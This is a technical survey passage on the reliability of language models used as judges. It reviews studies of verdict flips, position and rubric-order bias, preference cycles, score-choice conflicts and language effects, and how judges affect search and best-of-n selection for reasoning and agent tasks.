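Recent models' scores can also be much higher or lower than human scores. In *RealMath-Eval*, the best of four judges gave the same mark as an expert on only 38% of school pupils' maths solutions, while two human markers agreed on 82%. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert on 38% of the pupils' solutions but 68% of solutions written by language models. This gap suggests that results from machine-written answers, which make up most of these benchmarks, may not carry over to people's writing. The experiment didn't include comparisons, so it doesn't show whether they would have helped.

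Remeli and Hardt, in *Correct Looks Better* (2026), used correctness as the standard instead of human labels. Five judges, including OpenAI's o3, compared answers from 10 to 27 models on each of five benchmarks with known solutions. The ranking of models from a Bradley–Terry fit to these verdicts closely matched their ranking by accuracy. On four of the benchmarks, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order.

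They also had judges decide whether single answers were right or wrong, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. With a strong judge, these verdicts ranked the models about as well as comparing answers did. With a weak judge, comparing again did better, cutting the ranking error from 38% to 20%, although a verdict of right or wrong is much coarser than an averaged score.

In about 60% of the pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong. In these pairs, the judges relied on superficial features. Repetitive text in an answer could change a judge's probability of preferring one answer to the other from 81% to 29%. This effect disappeared when only one answer was right. However, the wrong answers in this test were ordinary mistakes, unlike those in LLMBar, which were meant to mislead the judge.

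## Tests of repeatability and consistency

Researchers can also test a judge without human labels by checking whether its verdicts are consistent. If two verdicts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

### Asking the same question again

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini 29 questions with two answers each. Each judge compared every pair of answers 50 times and also scored every answer 50 times, from 1 to 10. The flip rate for a question is the share of comparisons that differ from the most common verdict:

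flip rate = 1 − max(n_A, n_B, n_tie) / 50,

where the *n*'s count the verdicts for answer A, for answer B and for a tie. The average was 13.6%, but most questions were far below it. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while each judge had eight questions above 20%.

The verdicts often flipped on questions where the two answers had close average scores, typically 0.19 points apart for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that comparing two answers can make a tiny or nonexistent difference look decisive.

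Whether this is a fault depends on what the verdict is for. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. If two essay plans are equally good, a system that has to pick one can pick at random without ending up with a worse plan. But if the aim is to report which answer is better, the judge should call a tie, which the experiment counted as a possible verdict.

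The scores were probably even less repeatable than the choices. An answer's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the difference between two scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 × √2 ≈ 0.85. With a true gap of 0.36, scoring each answer once would put the two answers in the right order Φ(0.36 / 0.85) ≈ 66% of the time, whereas single choices matched the majority choice about 86% of the time. The 66% figure is a rough estimate because it uses one average gap for 29 different questions.

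The flips also had more than one cause. Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers, so some flips may come from position bias. The judges also ran at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one. At 0, the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining flips may come from small variations in how the provider's computers run the model.

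Both judges were small models from 2024 and 2025, but larger models flip their verdicts too. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro made the same 50 comparisons ten times at temperature 0. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 of them, and the average flip rate was 6.4%. The same chatbot won overall in all ten runs, so these flips matter more for choosing one answer than for ranking models.

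More votes make the result more repeatable. In Yagubyan's data, one vote matched the majority of all 50 votes in 86.6% of cases, three votes in about 90% and eleven in 95%. Reaching 90% on the 15 least stable questions took 15 votes. But rewording the instructions changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and repeating a single prompt would not reveal that.

### Changing the order of the answers

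A judge can give the same verdict every time it repeats a comparison and still be influenced by the order of the answers. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small judges repeated 100 comparisons without changing any verdict. Swapping the order of the answers changed between 19 and 47 of the 100 verdicts, depending on the judge.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested order on 650 questions with six answers each. Every judge compared all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is closer to choosing among five essay plans by one generator. The table shows how often the two verdicts on a pair were incompatible:

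| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% |
| People (50 questions) | 15% | 33% |

Some of these conflicts come from random sampling, since the judges ran at their default temperatures. A change from a win to a tie also counts as a conflict. The human figures include disagreement between people, because different people judged the two orders.

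If a judge gives incompatible verdicts when a pair is shown in both orders, at least one verdict is wrong. A judge that sees each pair in one random order will therefore be wrong on at least half of these pairs, on average. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that is at least 12.5% of the hard pairs.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured position bias differently, as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first. Among 21 judges on MT-bench, it ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models generally had low bias, such as 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.4 had 8.3. Norman and colleagues suppressed the judges' long reasoning, so the figures may differ when judges use it.

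Answer order can affect a judge's verdicts even when its average position preference is near zero. The judge may favour the first answer in some pairs and the second in others, so the effects cancel in the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no overall preference for either position on MT-bench, yet it gave incompatible verdicts on a quarter of Feng and colleagues' hard pairs.

Running each comparison in both orders balances out position bias but doubles the number of judgments, and it doesn't show which answer is better when the two verdicts conflict. If every conflict counts as a tie, a judge like Gemini 2.5 Pro leaves a quarter of the hard pairs undecided.

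Using a different rotation of the list for each of the five votes can balance the order without extra prompts. Feng and colleagues also reduced conflicts by 16% by having the judge write its criteria once per question and reuse them for every pair.

### Changing the order of the scores

Absolute rating has no second output to swap, but the prompt often contains a rubric that lists the possible scores and describes each one. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that this makes scoring a multiple-choice question. They put the scores 1 to 5 in ten different orders, with each score appearing twice in each position. Across these orders, a judge without position bias would pick each position 20% of the time.

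On SummEval, Google's Gemma 3 27B picked the option in the last position 31% of the time and the one in the first position 12%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, picking it 28% of the time and the last 17%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B picked each close to 20% of the time.

Averaging the scores over all ten orders, instead of using only the normal order, changed which of four answers scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes probably broke ties. At temperature 0, a judge nearly always gives an answer the same whole-number score each time, so answers often tie, while averages over ten orders seldom do. This would explain why the top answer changed on 21% to 38% of prompts even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had little position bias.

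Telling the judges to ignore the order of the scores had almost no effect. Adding examples for both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging over different orders also brought the scores closer to human scores, mainly for judges with a strong bias. Averaging over three orders gave about two thirds of the benefit of averaging over ten. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria, changing the order of the criteria moved one average score by as much as 0.8 points out of 5.

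### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose a judge prefers Plan 4 to Plan 1, Plan 1 to Plan 2, and Plan 2 to Plan 4. In a knockout between the three, one plan has to sit out the first comparison:

| First comparison | Second comparison | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 4 beats Plan 1 | Plan 2 beats Plan 4 | Plan 2 |
| Plan 1 beats Plan 2 | Plan 4 beats Plan 1 | Plan 4 |
| Plan 2 beats Plan 4 | Plan 1 beats Plan 2 | Plan 1 |

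The plan that sits out the first comparison always wins, so the draw decides the result. A round robin takes three comparisons instead of two and reveals the cycle, because each plan wins once. The total number of votes can then break the tie. If Plan 4 beat Plan 1 by 5–0, Plan 1 beat Plan 2 by 4–1 and Plan 2 beat Plan 4 by 3–2, then Plan 4 has seven votes and the others have four each. The 3–2 result is also the one most likely to be a mistake.

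Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. They used AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline model. For each question, the judge compared three chatbots' answers in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the verdicts formed a cycle on 4.0% of questions when the chatbots differed clearly in ability and on 8.4% when all three were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% throughout, close to the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each comparison.

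Across the four groups of chatbots in the main test, 178 of GPT-4-Turbo's 180 cycles involved position bias, meaning that the preferred answer in at least one pair changed with the order. Xu, Ruis and colleagues argue that the judge's reasoning also produces cycles, but the other two cycles are weak evidence for that. Pairs whose verdicts depend on order are also likely to be close in quality, and that closeness could be causing both the position bias and the cycles.

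Feng and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They had a judge compare six answers in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders, and counted how many of the 30 verdicts would have to change to fit a single ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, the average was 4.1. Conflicts between the two orders account for at least 3.75 of those changes, so cycles account for few of them.

Even a low rate of inconsistency can affect many selections, because a few outputs form many groups of three. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), judges compared eight summaries of each document, which make 56 groups of three. On average, 0.8% to 4.1% of the groups were inconsistent, but for one judge and one criterion, two thirds of the documents had at least one inconsistent group.

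The choice of baseline affected how chatbots ranked. Xu, Ruis and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots 20 times, using each one as the baseline once, and only 20% kept the same rank throughout. GPT-4o ranked above GPT-4-Turbo when the baseline was Llama 3 70B and below it when the baseline was Claude 3 Opus. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since several chatbots had nearly equal win rates.

To address this, they compared every pair of models in a round robin and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. After a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964, a modest gain given that it took 190 pairings instead of 19. A schedule based on Swiss pairing needed fewer pairings than the round robin and did almost as well.

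### When the score and the choice disagree

A judge can also score one answer lower than another and then prefer it in a comparison. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested for this on 10,800 pairs of answers, with scores from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's scores and choices conflicted on 28.0% of pairs, and Llama 3.1 70B's did on 23.3%. These figures include pairs where one method gave a tie and the other a winner, which happens often when there are only five possible scores.

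To reduce the conflicts, TrustJudge has the judge score out of 100, averages the possible scores weighted by the judge's probabilities, and converts the result back to the original scale. Conflicts fell to 22.6% for GPT-4o and 14.9% for Llama. G-Eval, the averaging method mentioned earlier, had already reduced them to 23.2% and 15.8%, so TrustJudge's other changes helped only a little.

When comparing two answers, TrustJudge adds up the probability of each verdict over both orders. Suppose that when answer A comes first, a judge gives probabilities of 0.70 that A is better, 0.25 that B is better and 0.05 that they tie. When A comes second, the probabilities are 0.40 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.05 for a tie. The most likely verdict changes with the order, but the sums are 1.10 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.10 for a tie, so TrustJudge picks A.

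With TrustJudge, the share of four-answer groups with inconsistent preferences fell from 11.7% to 2.8% for GPT-4o and from 7.2% to 1.9% for Llama. Most of the original inconsistencies involved ties, such as A tying with B, B tying with C, and A beating C. That pattern can be reasonable, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. TrustJudge removes many such cases by breaking the ties, which doesn't necessarily make its choices better. Llama's accuracy rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%, on a measure that counted every tie as wrong.

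Scoring and comparison disagree most when the answers are similar. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores and comparisons gave the same result on 69% of easy pairs but only 33% of hard ones. Two unrelated methods could agree about that often by chance, since each pair has three possible results.

### Different scores in different languages

Models can also score the same content differently depending on its language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) used questions and answers that professionals had translated from English into 22 other languages. Four judge models scored each answer from 1 to 5, and four reward models scored the same answers on their own scales. The judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Answers in Hindi and Hebrew scored high, and those in Italian, French and Spanish scored low. Answers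 tended to score higher in languages with less text on the web.

A test that checks only how models rank answers would miss a shift in scores between languages, because the models usually rank the better answer first in every language, often more than 90% of the time. The shift matters when a system accepts every answer above a fixed score. In a set of safety questions, one reward model accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, although it ranked 93% of the English pairs and 87% of the Ukrainian pairs correctly.

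This is a real example of the changing standard described earlier in the measurement theory. If some essay plans were in English and others in Hindi, scoring them separately might favour the Hindi ones. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether judges would avoid this error if they saw both languages together.

Setting a separate threshold for each language doesn't fully solve the problem, because the system first has to identify the language. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside English text, a language detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English. The lower English threshold then applied to those prompts, and the acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%.

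### Consistent but wrong

Inconsistent judges tend to be less accurate. Across 13 judges, Feng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between how often a judge gave conflicting verdicts when the order of the answers changed and its error rate on LLMBar's misleading pairs. On RewardBench 2, a newer set of labelled answers, the correlation was 0.89. Consistency tests can therefore help identify weak judges before anyone collects labels.

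A judge can pass these tests by making the same mistake every time. Qwen 3 8B was among the most repeatable judges that Norman and colleagues tested, with a score of 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest position bias. Swapping the order of the answers reveals position bias, but not a preference for some feature of the answers, such as length. A program that scored answers by length and always chose the longer one would give the same verdict every time, in either order, and its choices would never form a cycle or contradict its scores.

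Adding more judges doesn't solve this if they share the preference. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) combined the verdicts of several judges and gave more weight to those with more consistent preferences. This improved agreement with human scores, but they warn that without ground truth the method can't distinguish a consistent, biased majority from a correct minority.

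## Experiments on choosing the next step of a search

Search experiments test a judge by having it pick which partial solution to continue, then counting how many tasks the generator solves. In the few experiments that try both methods, choosing the best option usually leads to slightly more solved tasks than scoring each one, but using a more accurate judge helps much more.

### Judging unfinished work

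How good a partial solution is depends partly on who will finish it. Opening the essay with the hardest objection, as in Plan 4, is a good plan only for a writer who can answer the objection. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) expresses this with a quantity from reinforcement learning, Q(s, a), which is the probability that the generator solves the task if it takes step *a* from state *s* and then continues as usual. A judge that picks the next step is in effect estimating Q, so it has to predict the generator's later work as well as assess the work so far. The judge's rubric in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026), a recent descendant of Tree of Thoughts, covers both how well a step fits the earlier ones and how good the final answer is likely to be.

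Unfinished work also gives the judge less evidence. A system can run a finished program to see what it does, but a partial program often won't run. In early trials for *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) found that language models struggled to evaluate partial programs. The researchers therefore had the generator complete each partial program several times and gave it the highest score any completion received.

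Errors also accumulate from step to step. Suppose a search keeps one candidate at each step, and only one candidate leads to a solution. A judge that picks the right candidate 90% of the time gets through five steps with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%. At 80%, the probability is 33%. The odds are often better in real tasks, because several candidates may lead to a solution and a search can keep more than one. But if the judge gives a wrong step a high score, the search may explore only what follows from that step. This happened to Chen and colleagues, whose search committed to the wrong partial program and hardly explored the alternatives.

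### How accurate the judge has to be

Chen and colleagues compared tree search with best-of-n on three sets of problems. Spider and Bird ask for a database query that answers a question, and for the third set, GSM8K, the solutions were written as Python programs. The generator was CodeLlama-13B, and best-of-n chose among five finished programs.

One experiment controlled the judge's accuracy by using a simulated judge with access to the correct results. This judge returned the right score with a set probability and a reversed score otherwise. When that probability was 80% or lower, tree search did worse than best-of-n. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and began to do better than best-of-n.

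They then tried real judges. They asked the judge whether each program was correct, one program at a time, and used its probability of answering "Yes" as the program's score. Given a correct and an incorrect program, GPT-4-Turbo scored the correct one higher in about 76% of the database pairs and 94% of the maths pairs. GPT-3.5 did so in 64% to 67% of the database pairs and 72% of the maths pairs. Running the programs and showing the judge the results raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 90% on Spider and 89% on Bird.

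Even with this help, tree search did only about as well as best-of-n. It solved 66.0% of the problems on Spider, against 67.0% for best-of-n, and 22.7% on Bird, against 22.3%. It also took about 15 times as long on Bird, mostly because of the time spent generating completions. With a perfect simulated judge, tree search reached 76.2% on Spider and best-of-n reached 71.0%, so the real judge's errors were limiting the search.

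A real judge that is right 90% of the time may be less useful than the simulated one because its errors aren't random. If it overrates a certain kind of wrong program, a longer search has more chances to find one. With the strongest judge on Spider, best-of-n correctly answered 28 questions that tree search missed. In 17 of them, the judge had scored a wrong program above a correct one.

The 90% figure is the accuracy at which tree search starts to beat best-of-n, which also uses the judge. Beating the generator working alone can take less. Let V(s) be the generator's average chance of success from state *s*. Bhandari and colleagues prove that adding a judge does no harm overall if

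E[Q(s, a) − V(s)] ≥ 0,

where the average is over the states the search reaches and the steps the judge picks. The judge can therefore make some bad choices, as long as its picks are on average at least as good as the steps the generator would have taken. In the database experiments, Chen and colleagues needed an accuracy of about 80% to beat a single program, but they wrote that program by always taking the most probable word, which usually works better than random sampling.

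### Comparing pairs of partial solutions

All the judges in that study scored each program separately. Zhang and colleagues changed Tree of Thoughts to use their knockout method, which compares candidates in random pairs. Losing candidates can return in later rounds of the search.

In the paper's illustration, steps 1 and 3 win the first round and the generator extends them into steps 4 to 8. The second round compares these new steps with step 2, which lost the first round, and this time step 2 is one of the two winners. The right path can therefore still be recovered after a wrong verdict. The depth-first search in Tree of Thoughts can also return to earlier steps, but it needs a threshold chosen in advance.

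In the version that stops early on easy pairs, the program calculates, after *r* comparisons, the share *p* that the first candidate has won and a margin of error,

c = √( ln(4r² / δ) / (2r) ),

where δ is the accepted chance of a wrong result. It stops when *p* differs from one half by more than *c*, less a small tolerance. In the experiments, however, the limit was three comparisons per pair. After one or two comparisons, *c* is at least 0.83, while *p* can't differ from one half by more than 0.5. The rule could stop early only with a very loose tolerance, so this variant was probably close to a majority of three.

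Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and tested each change to Tree of Thoughts separately. AQuA is a set of 254 multiple-choice maths questions, and the Sudoku column averages three sizes of grid. The first three columns of figures show the percentage solved:

| How the search picks steps | AQuA | Game of 24 | Sudoku | Cost per Game of 24 puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores each step once | 57.1 | 34.3 | 60.0 | $0.015 |
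| Scores each step several times | 57.6 | 40.0 | 66.7 | $0.045 |
| Compares pairs instead | 59.0 | 36.3 | 65.6 | $0.015 |
| Scores once, keeps discarded steps | 58.0 | 39.0 | 72.2 | $0.027 |
| Compares pairs, keeps discarded steps | 61.4 | 40.0 | 74.4 | $0.026 |
| Same, with up to three comparisons per pair | 63.0 | 41.0 | 75.5 | $0.065 |

Comparing alone, shown in the third row, added 1.9 percentage points on AQuA (about five questions) and 2.0 on Game of 24 (about two puzzles). The standard deviation between repeated runs was two to four points, and the main experiments had only three runs, so gains this small could be due to chance.

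Using pairwise comparison and keeping discarded steps added a combined 4.3 points on AQuA and 5.7 on Game of 24. Pairwise comparison alone accounts for less than half of the gain on each task. On Game of 24, most of the gain could have come from keeping discarded steps, which added 4.7 points even when the judge scored steps instead of comparing them.

Scoring each step several times and taking the most common verdict reached 40.0% on Game of 24, the same as the combined method. This fits the measurement theory, in which repeated scores reduce random error just as a shared standard does. But it took three times as much computation as scoring once, while comparing pairs took no more than scoring once. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) uses repeated scoring for agents that act through a real or simulated body. The judge gives several yes-or-no verdicts on each possible action, and the agent takes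 the action with the highest average.

AQuA is a weaker test of judging partial work than it seems, because the prompt for generating a "step" asked for an answer, so many of the steps were complete solutions, and the system chose its final answer by majority vote. The Sudoku test had only ten puzzles of each size, so one puzzle changes a run's result for that size by 10 percentage points. Comparing alone made no difference on the 4-by-4 grids, where both methods averaged 46.7%.

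Comparing each pair eight times instead of once raised accuracy on AQuA slightly, from 61.4% to 64.7%, but the judge had to process about nine times as much text.

Zhang and colleagues were concerned about long prompts, so they didn't test the original Tree of Thoughts method of voting on all the steps at once. Their concern was reasonable with GPT-3.5, but later experiments with stronger models successfully used lists of candidates.

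### Choosing an agent's next action from a list

An agent is a model that works on a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or running a command, and getting the result of each before choosing the next. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) tested several search methods on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and work with files. The main model was GPT-4.1.

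In step-wise best-of-n, the agent generates several possible next steps, the judge picks one, and the agent continues from there. With four candidates per step, the judge either scored each candidate or chose from a list of all of them. The team also tried beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at a time, and a tree search that runs separate beam searches in parallel. The table shows the percentage of questions solved:

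| Search | Scoring | Choosing from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Step-wise best-of-n | 56.4 | 58.8 |
| Beam search | 53.9 | 57.0 |
| Tree search | 50.9 | 55.8 |

Without search, the agent solved 55.8% of the questions, so beam search and tree search did worse than a single attempt when the judge gave scores. Choosing from a list solved four, five and eight more questions than scoring did. These differences are small, and the team doesn't report how much results vary between runs, but choosing did better in all three searches.

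The team tried majority voting only on final answers. With four complete attempts per question, taking the most common answer solved 56.8% of the questions, scoring each answer solved 59.4%, and choosing from a list of the answers solved 63.0%. Choosing among complete attempts beat choosing at every step, except on the 26 hardest questions, where step-wise best-of-n solved ten and ordinary best-of-n solved eight.

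### Judging each command before it runs

Some agents work in a terminal, where they type commands to a computer. A bad command can install the wrong software or overwrite a file, and the agent may be unable to undo it. Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Harness*, had a judge choose among several possible commands before the agent ran one. They tried all three ways of judging on 98 tasks, with three runs per task. The generator was TMAX-9B, a small model trained for terminal work, and in most tests the same model was the judge:

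| Judge and method | Solved with 4 candidates | Solved with 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| TMAX-9B, one choice from a list | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B, separate scores | 52.7% | 52.4% |
| TMAX-9B, pairwise comparisons | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one choice from a list | 64.6% | 68.0% |

Without a judge, the agent solved 50.0%. Pairwise comparison worked best for the small judge, but it beat scoring with eight candidates by only seven runs out of 294. Even its 4.8-point gain over no judge has a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to 10.2, so the ranking of the three methods is uncertain.

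The stronger judge made a much larger difference. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 points more than TMAX-9B with the same method and number of candidates. Kang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol only with the list because of the cost, so the experiment doesn't show whether pairwise comparison would have helped a strong judge too.

Pairwise comparison needed 22 to 25 prompts for each set of eight different commands. For each prompt, the judge scored both commands and named a winner. The program gave more weight to wins with a larger gap in score. Over a whole run, the judge wrote about 126,000 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 7,000 for separate scores and 600 for lists.

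Sampling more verdicts on the same pairs didn't help. Kang and colleagues trained another copy of TMAX-9B to imitate GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons, and this raised the success rate to 57.1%. When the trained judge gave five verdicts on each pair instead of one, the rate fell to 53.4%, though the drop may be due to chance.

Many of the trained judge's remaining errors came from having to predict what a command would do. Another model reviewed cases where the trained judge disagreed with GPT-5.6 Sol and picked out the clear mistakes. About two thirds of these concerned a command's effect or whether it could run. The two judges also agreed less as the task went on. The share of cases where they chose the same command as best fell from 68% in the first four turns to 54% in turns 17 to 32.

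Bhandari and colleagues tested larger models on 89 terminal tasks. They judged candidates only in lists, because they had found pairwise tournaments too expensive in small trials and expected that scoring each candidate separately would need several criteria and repeated prompts. Judging raised the success rate of K2-Horizon, a model with 375 billion parameters, from 73.3% to 77.9% with four candidates per turn and to 76.7% with eight. The smaller Qwen3.6-35B improved from 47.5% to 52.8% with four and 55.2% with eight. Choosing between two candidates made almost no difference.

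The agents also took 40% to 50% fewer turns. The judges favoured commands that edited files or ran tests over commands that only read files, and they often avoided commands that had already failed. But each attempt used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many output tokens, because the generator wrote several candidates per turn and the judge reasoned about them.

Both judges were stronger than the generators. One of them, Kimi-K3, solves about 88% of these tasks on its own in public tests, though those tests ran it with different software. If Kimi-K3 is available to judge every command, letting it do the task itself might therefore work better.

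### When the other options matter

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, point out that some choices require seeing all the options. Suppose the task is to choose the tool with the middle price. Among prices of 2, 5 and 8, the right choice is 5, but if the 8 becomes a 1, the right choice is 2. A judge that scores each tool separately gives the tools priced 2 and 5 the same scores in both cases, so it must get at least one of these choices wrong. Choosing between a cautious and a risky next step could similarly depend on which other steps are available.

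Li and colleagues tested this on individual agent decisions rather than whole tasks. The judges were versions of a two-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained either to score each option separately or to judge all the options together. For choosing a software function, the best judge given all the options together was right 93.4% of the time, and the best separate scorer 91.1%. On another set of choices, Open-Jev, separate scoring did better, at 62.6% to 41.6%. Li and colleagues attribute part of that gap to the answer format, because the judges given all the options together could be sensitive to the order of the options.

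The answer format also mattered for long lists. On 1,312 steps of web tasks, judges had to pick the right part of a page from up to 16 or up to 64 options. The accuracy of a judge that saw the whole list and named an option by its label fell from 18.8% with the shorter list to 7.3% with the longer one. A judge that saw the same list but scored each option with an added network component fell only from 16.3% to 13.1%. The best separate scorer fell from 16.5% to 14.1%. Most of the first judge's loss therefore seems to come from having to name one label among up to 64, rather than from seeing so many options together.

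## Experiments on choosing among finished answers

In best-of-n selection, the judge chooses among complete answers, so it no longer has to predict what the generator will do next, and researchers can check whether it picked a good one. Comparing answers beats scoring them in most of these experiments, but the advantage depends on how often the scores tie and how many prompts each method uses.

### The share of the possible gain

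Landesberg measures selection by recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge captures:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best answer − random pick).

Each term is quality averaged over all questions. Random picking has a recovery of 0%, perfect picking has 100%, and a judge that does worse than random has a negative recovery.

A judge can often pick the best answer and still have a low recovery. Take the earlier example of four answers with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, where a random pick averages 0.7425. A judge that picks the best answer half the time and the next best otherwise averages 0.80, so its recovery is

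(0.80 − 0.7425) / (0.90 − 0.7425) ≈ 37%.

In an idealised case, recovery equals a correlation. Suppose the qualities *O* of the answers to one question follow a standard normal distribution, and the judge's score is

S = ρO + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where *Z* is independent noise with the same distribution. The correlation between score and quality is then ρ. An answer with a score of *S* has an average quality of ρS, so the quality of the top-scoring answer is on average ρ times the top score. The scores have the same distribution as the qualities, so the top score is on average as high as the top quality. A random pick averages zero, and recovery is therefore ρ, however many answers there are.

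### Ties in GPT-5's scores

Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena. Three of the four answers came from Llama 3.3 70B and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 had to give each score as a whole number from 0 to 100, with no explanation.

The scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same question. The formula would predict a recovery of 27%, and the actual recovery was 21.0%. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

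Ties explain part of this weak result. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, while the reference labels tied in 16%. On 99% of the questions, at least two answers shared the top score, so the pick was partly random. Twenty levels would have been enough if GPT-5 had spread its scores over them. In Landesberg's simulation, replacing a continuous scale with 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, though five levels lowered it to 40.8%.

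On 500 questions, averaging five scores per answer reduced ties for first place from 99% of questions to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Scoring again only when the top two answers were close gave nearly the same accuracy, 51.0%, with about 8 prompts per question instead of 20. In a trial on 300 questions, telling the judge to think step by step lowered accuracy from 39% to 35%.

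Other judges recovered much more with the same kind of scoring. On a sample of 500 questions, GPT-5.2 recovered 69.4% of the possible gain and gave tied scores to 25% of pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B both tied on about 60% of pairs, but Claude recovered 47.7% of the gain and Llama 18.6%, so the tie rate alone doesn't reliably show how well a judge selects.

Recovery also depends on the candidates. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each question's candidates, GPT-5's recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, because avoiding a terrible answer is easy and gains a lot. A system that samples several answers from one generator will seldom have such an easy choice. In a small trial of such a system, with 24 questions and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, scoring recovered only 2.2%.

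### Two answers, then four

To find out whether comparing would help, Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers both ways:

| Method | Ties | Correct, with ties counted as half | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each answer | 59.8% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Comparing the two | 3.9% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from pairs on which the scores had tied. There were 3,662 such pairs for which the reference labels did favour one answer, and comparing picked that answer 78.5% of the time. A random pick would be right half the time, so deciding the tied pairs should add about

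0.6 × (0.785 − 0.5) ≈ 0.17,

or 17 of the 20 percentage points. Averaging repeated scores had removed most ties for little gain in accuracy, so seeing the answers together probably gave GPT-5 information that more scores would not have. But the instructions differed too. The comparison prompt told GPT-5 to choose unless the answers were truly indistinguishable, while the scoring prompt didn't ask it to avoid equal scores.

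The 7,000 pairs include 500 easy control pairs, each with one deliberately unhelpful answer. Both methods get nearly all of these right, which raises both recovery figures. Even if the control pairs accounted for all of the 21.1% that scoring recovered, comparing would still have recovered about 51% of the gain on the other pairs ((61.2 − 21.1) / (100 − 21.1)).

Landesberg then ran a stricter test with four answers per question and counted the tokens. Scoring took four prompts per question, and comparing every pair took six. A third version used only four of the six comparisons, to bring the cost closer to that of scoring. The table shows recovery:

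| Judge | Questions | Scoring | All six pairs | Four of the six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Scoring did better with both judges, although comparing all six pairs used more than twice as many tokens.

Both results can be right, because comparing helps most when scores fail to separate the answers. Choosing by GPT-5's scores recovered 79.8% on these 40 questions, against 21.0% in the main test. Landesberg doesn't explain the jump, but choosing by score couldn't have worked so well if most choices had been left to chance, so comparing had much less to add. GPT-4.1-mini may also be poor at comparing, like the small judges that did better with separate scores in Wang and colleagues' tests.

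Choosing among four answers also requires combining the verdicts of six pairwise comparisons, whereas one comparison is enough to choose between two. Each of the four answers takes part in three comparisons, and wrong verdicts can leave two or three answers tied for first place. If all six verdicts were coin tosses, such a tie would occur half the time.

The samples are also very small. GPT-5's 11-point gap on 40 questions is roughly equivalent to picking the best answer instead of a random one on four or five of them. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery from scoring was 43.6% on the earlier 500 questions and 26.2% on these 100, so the figure can vary a lot between sets of questions.

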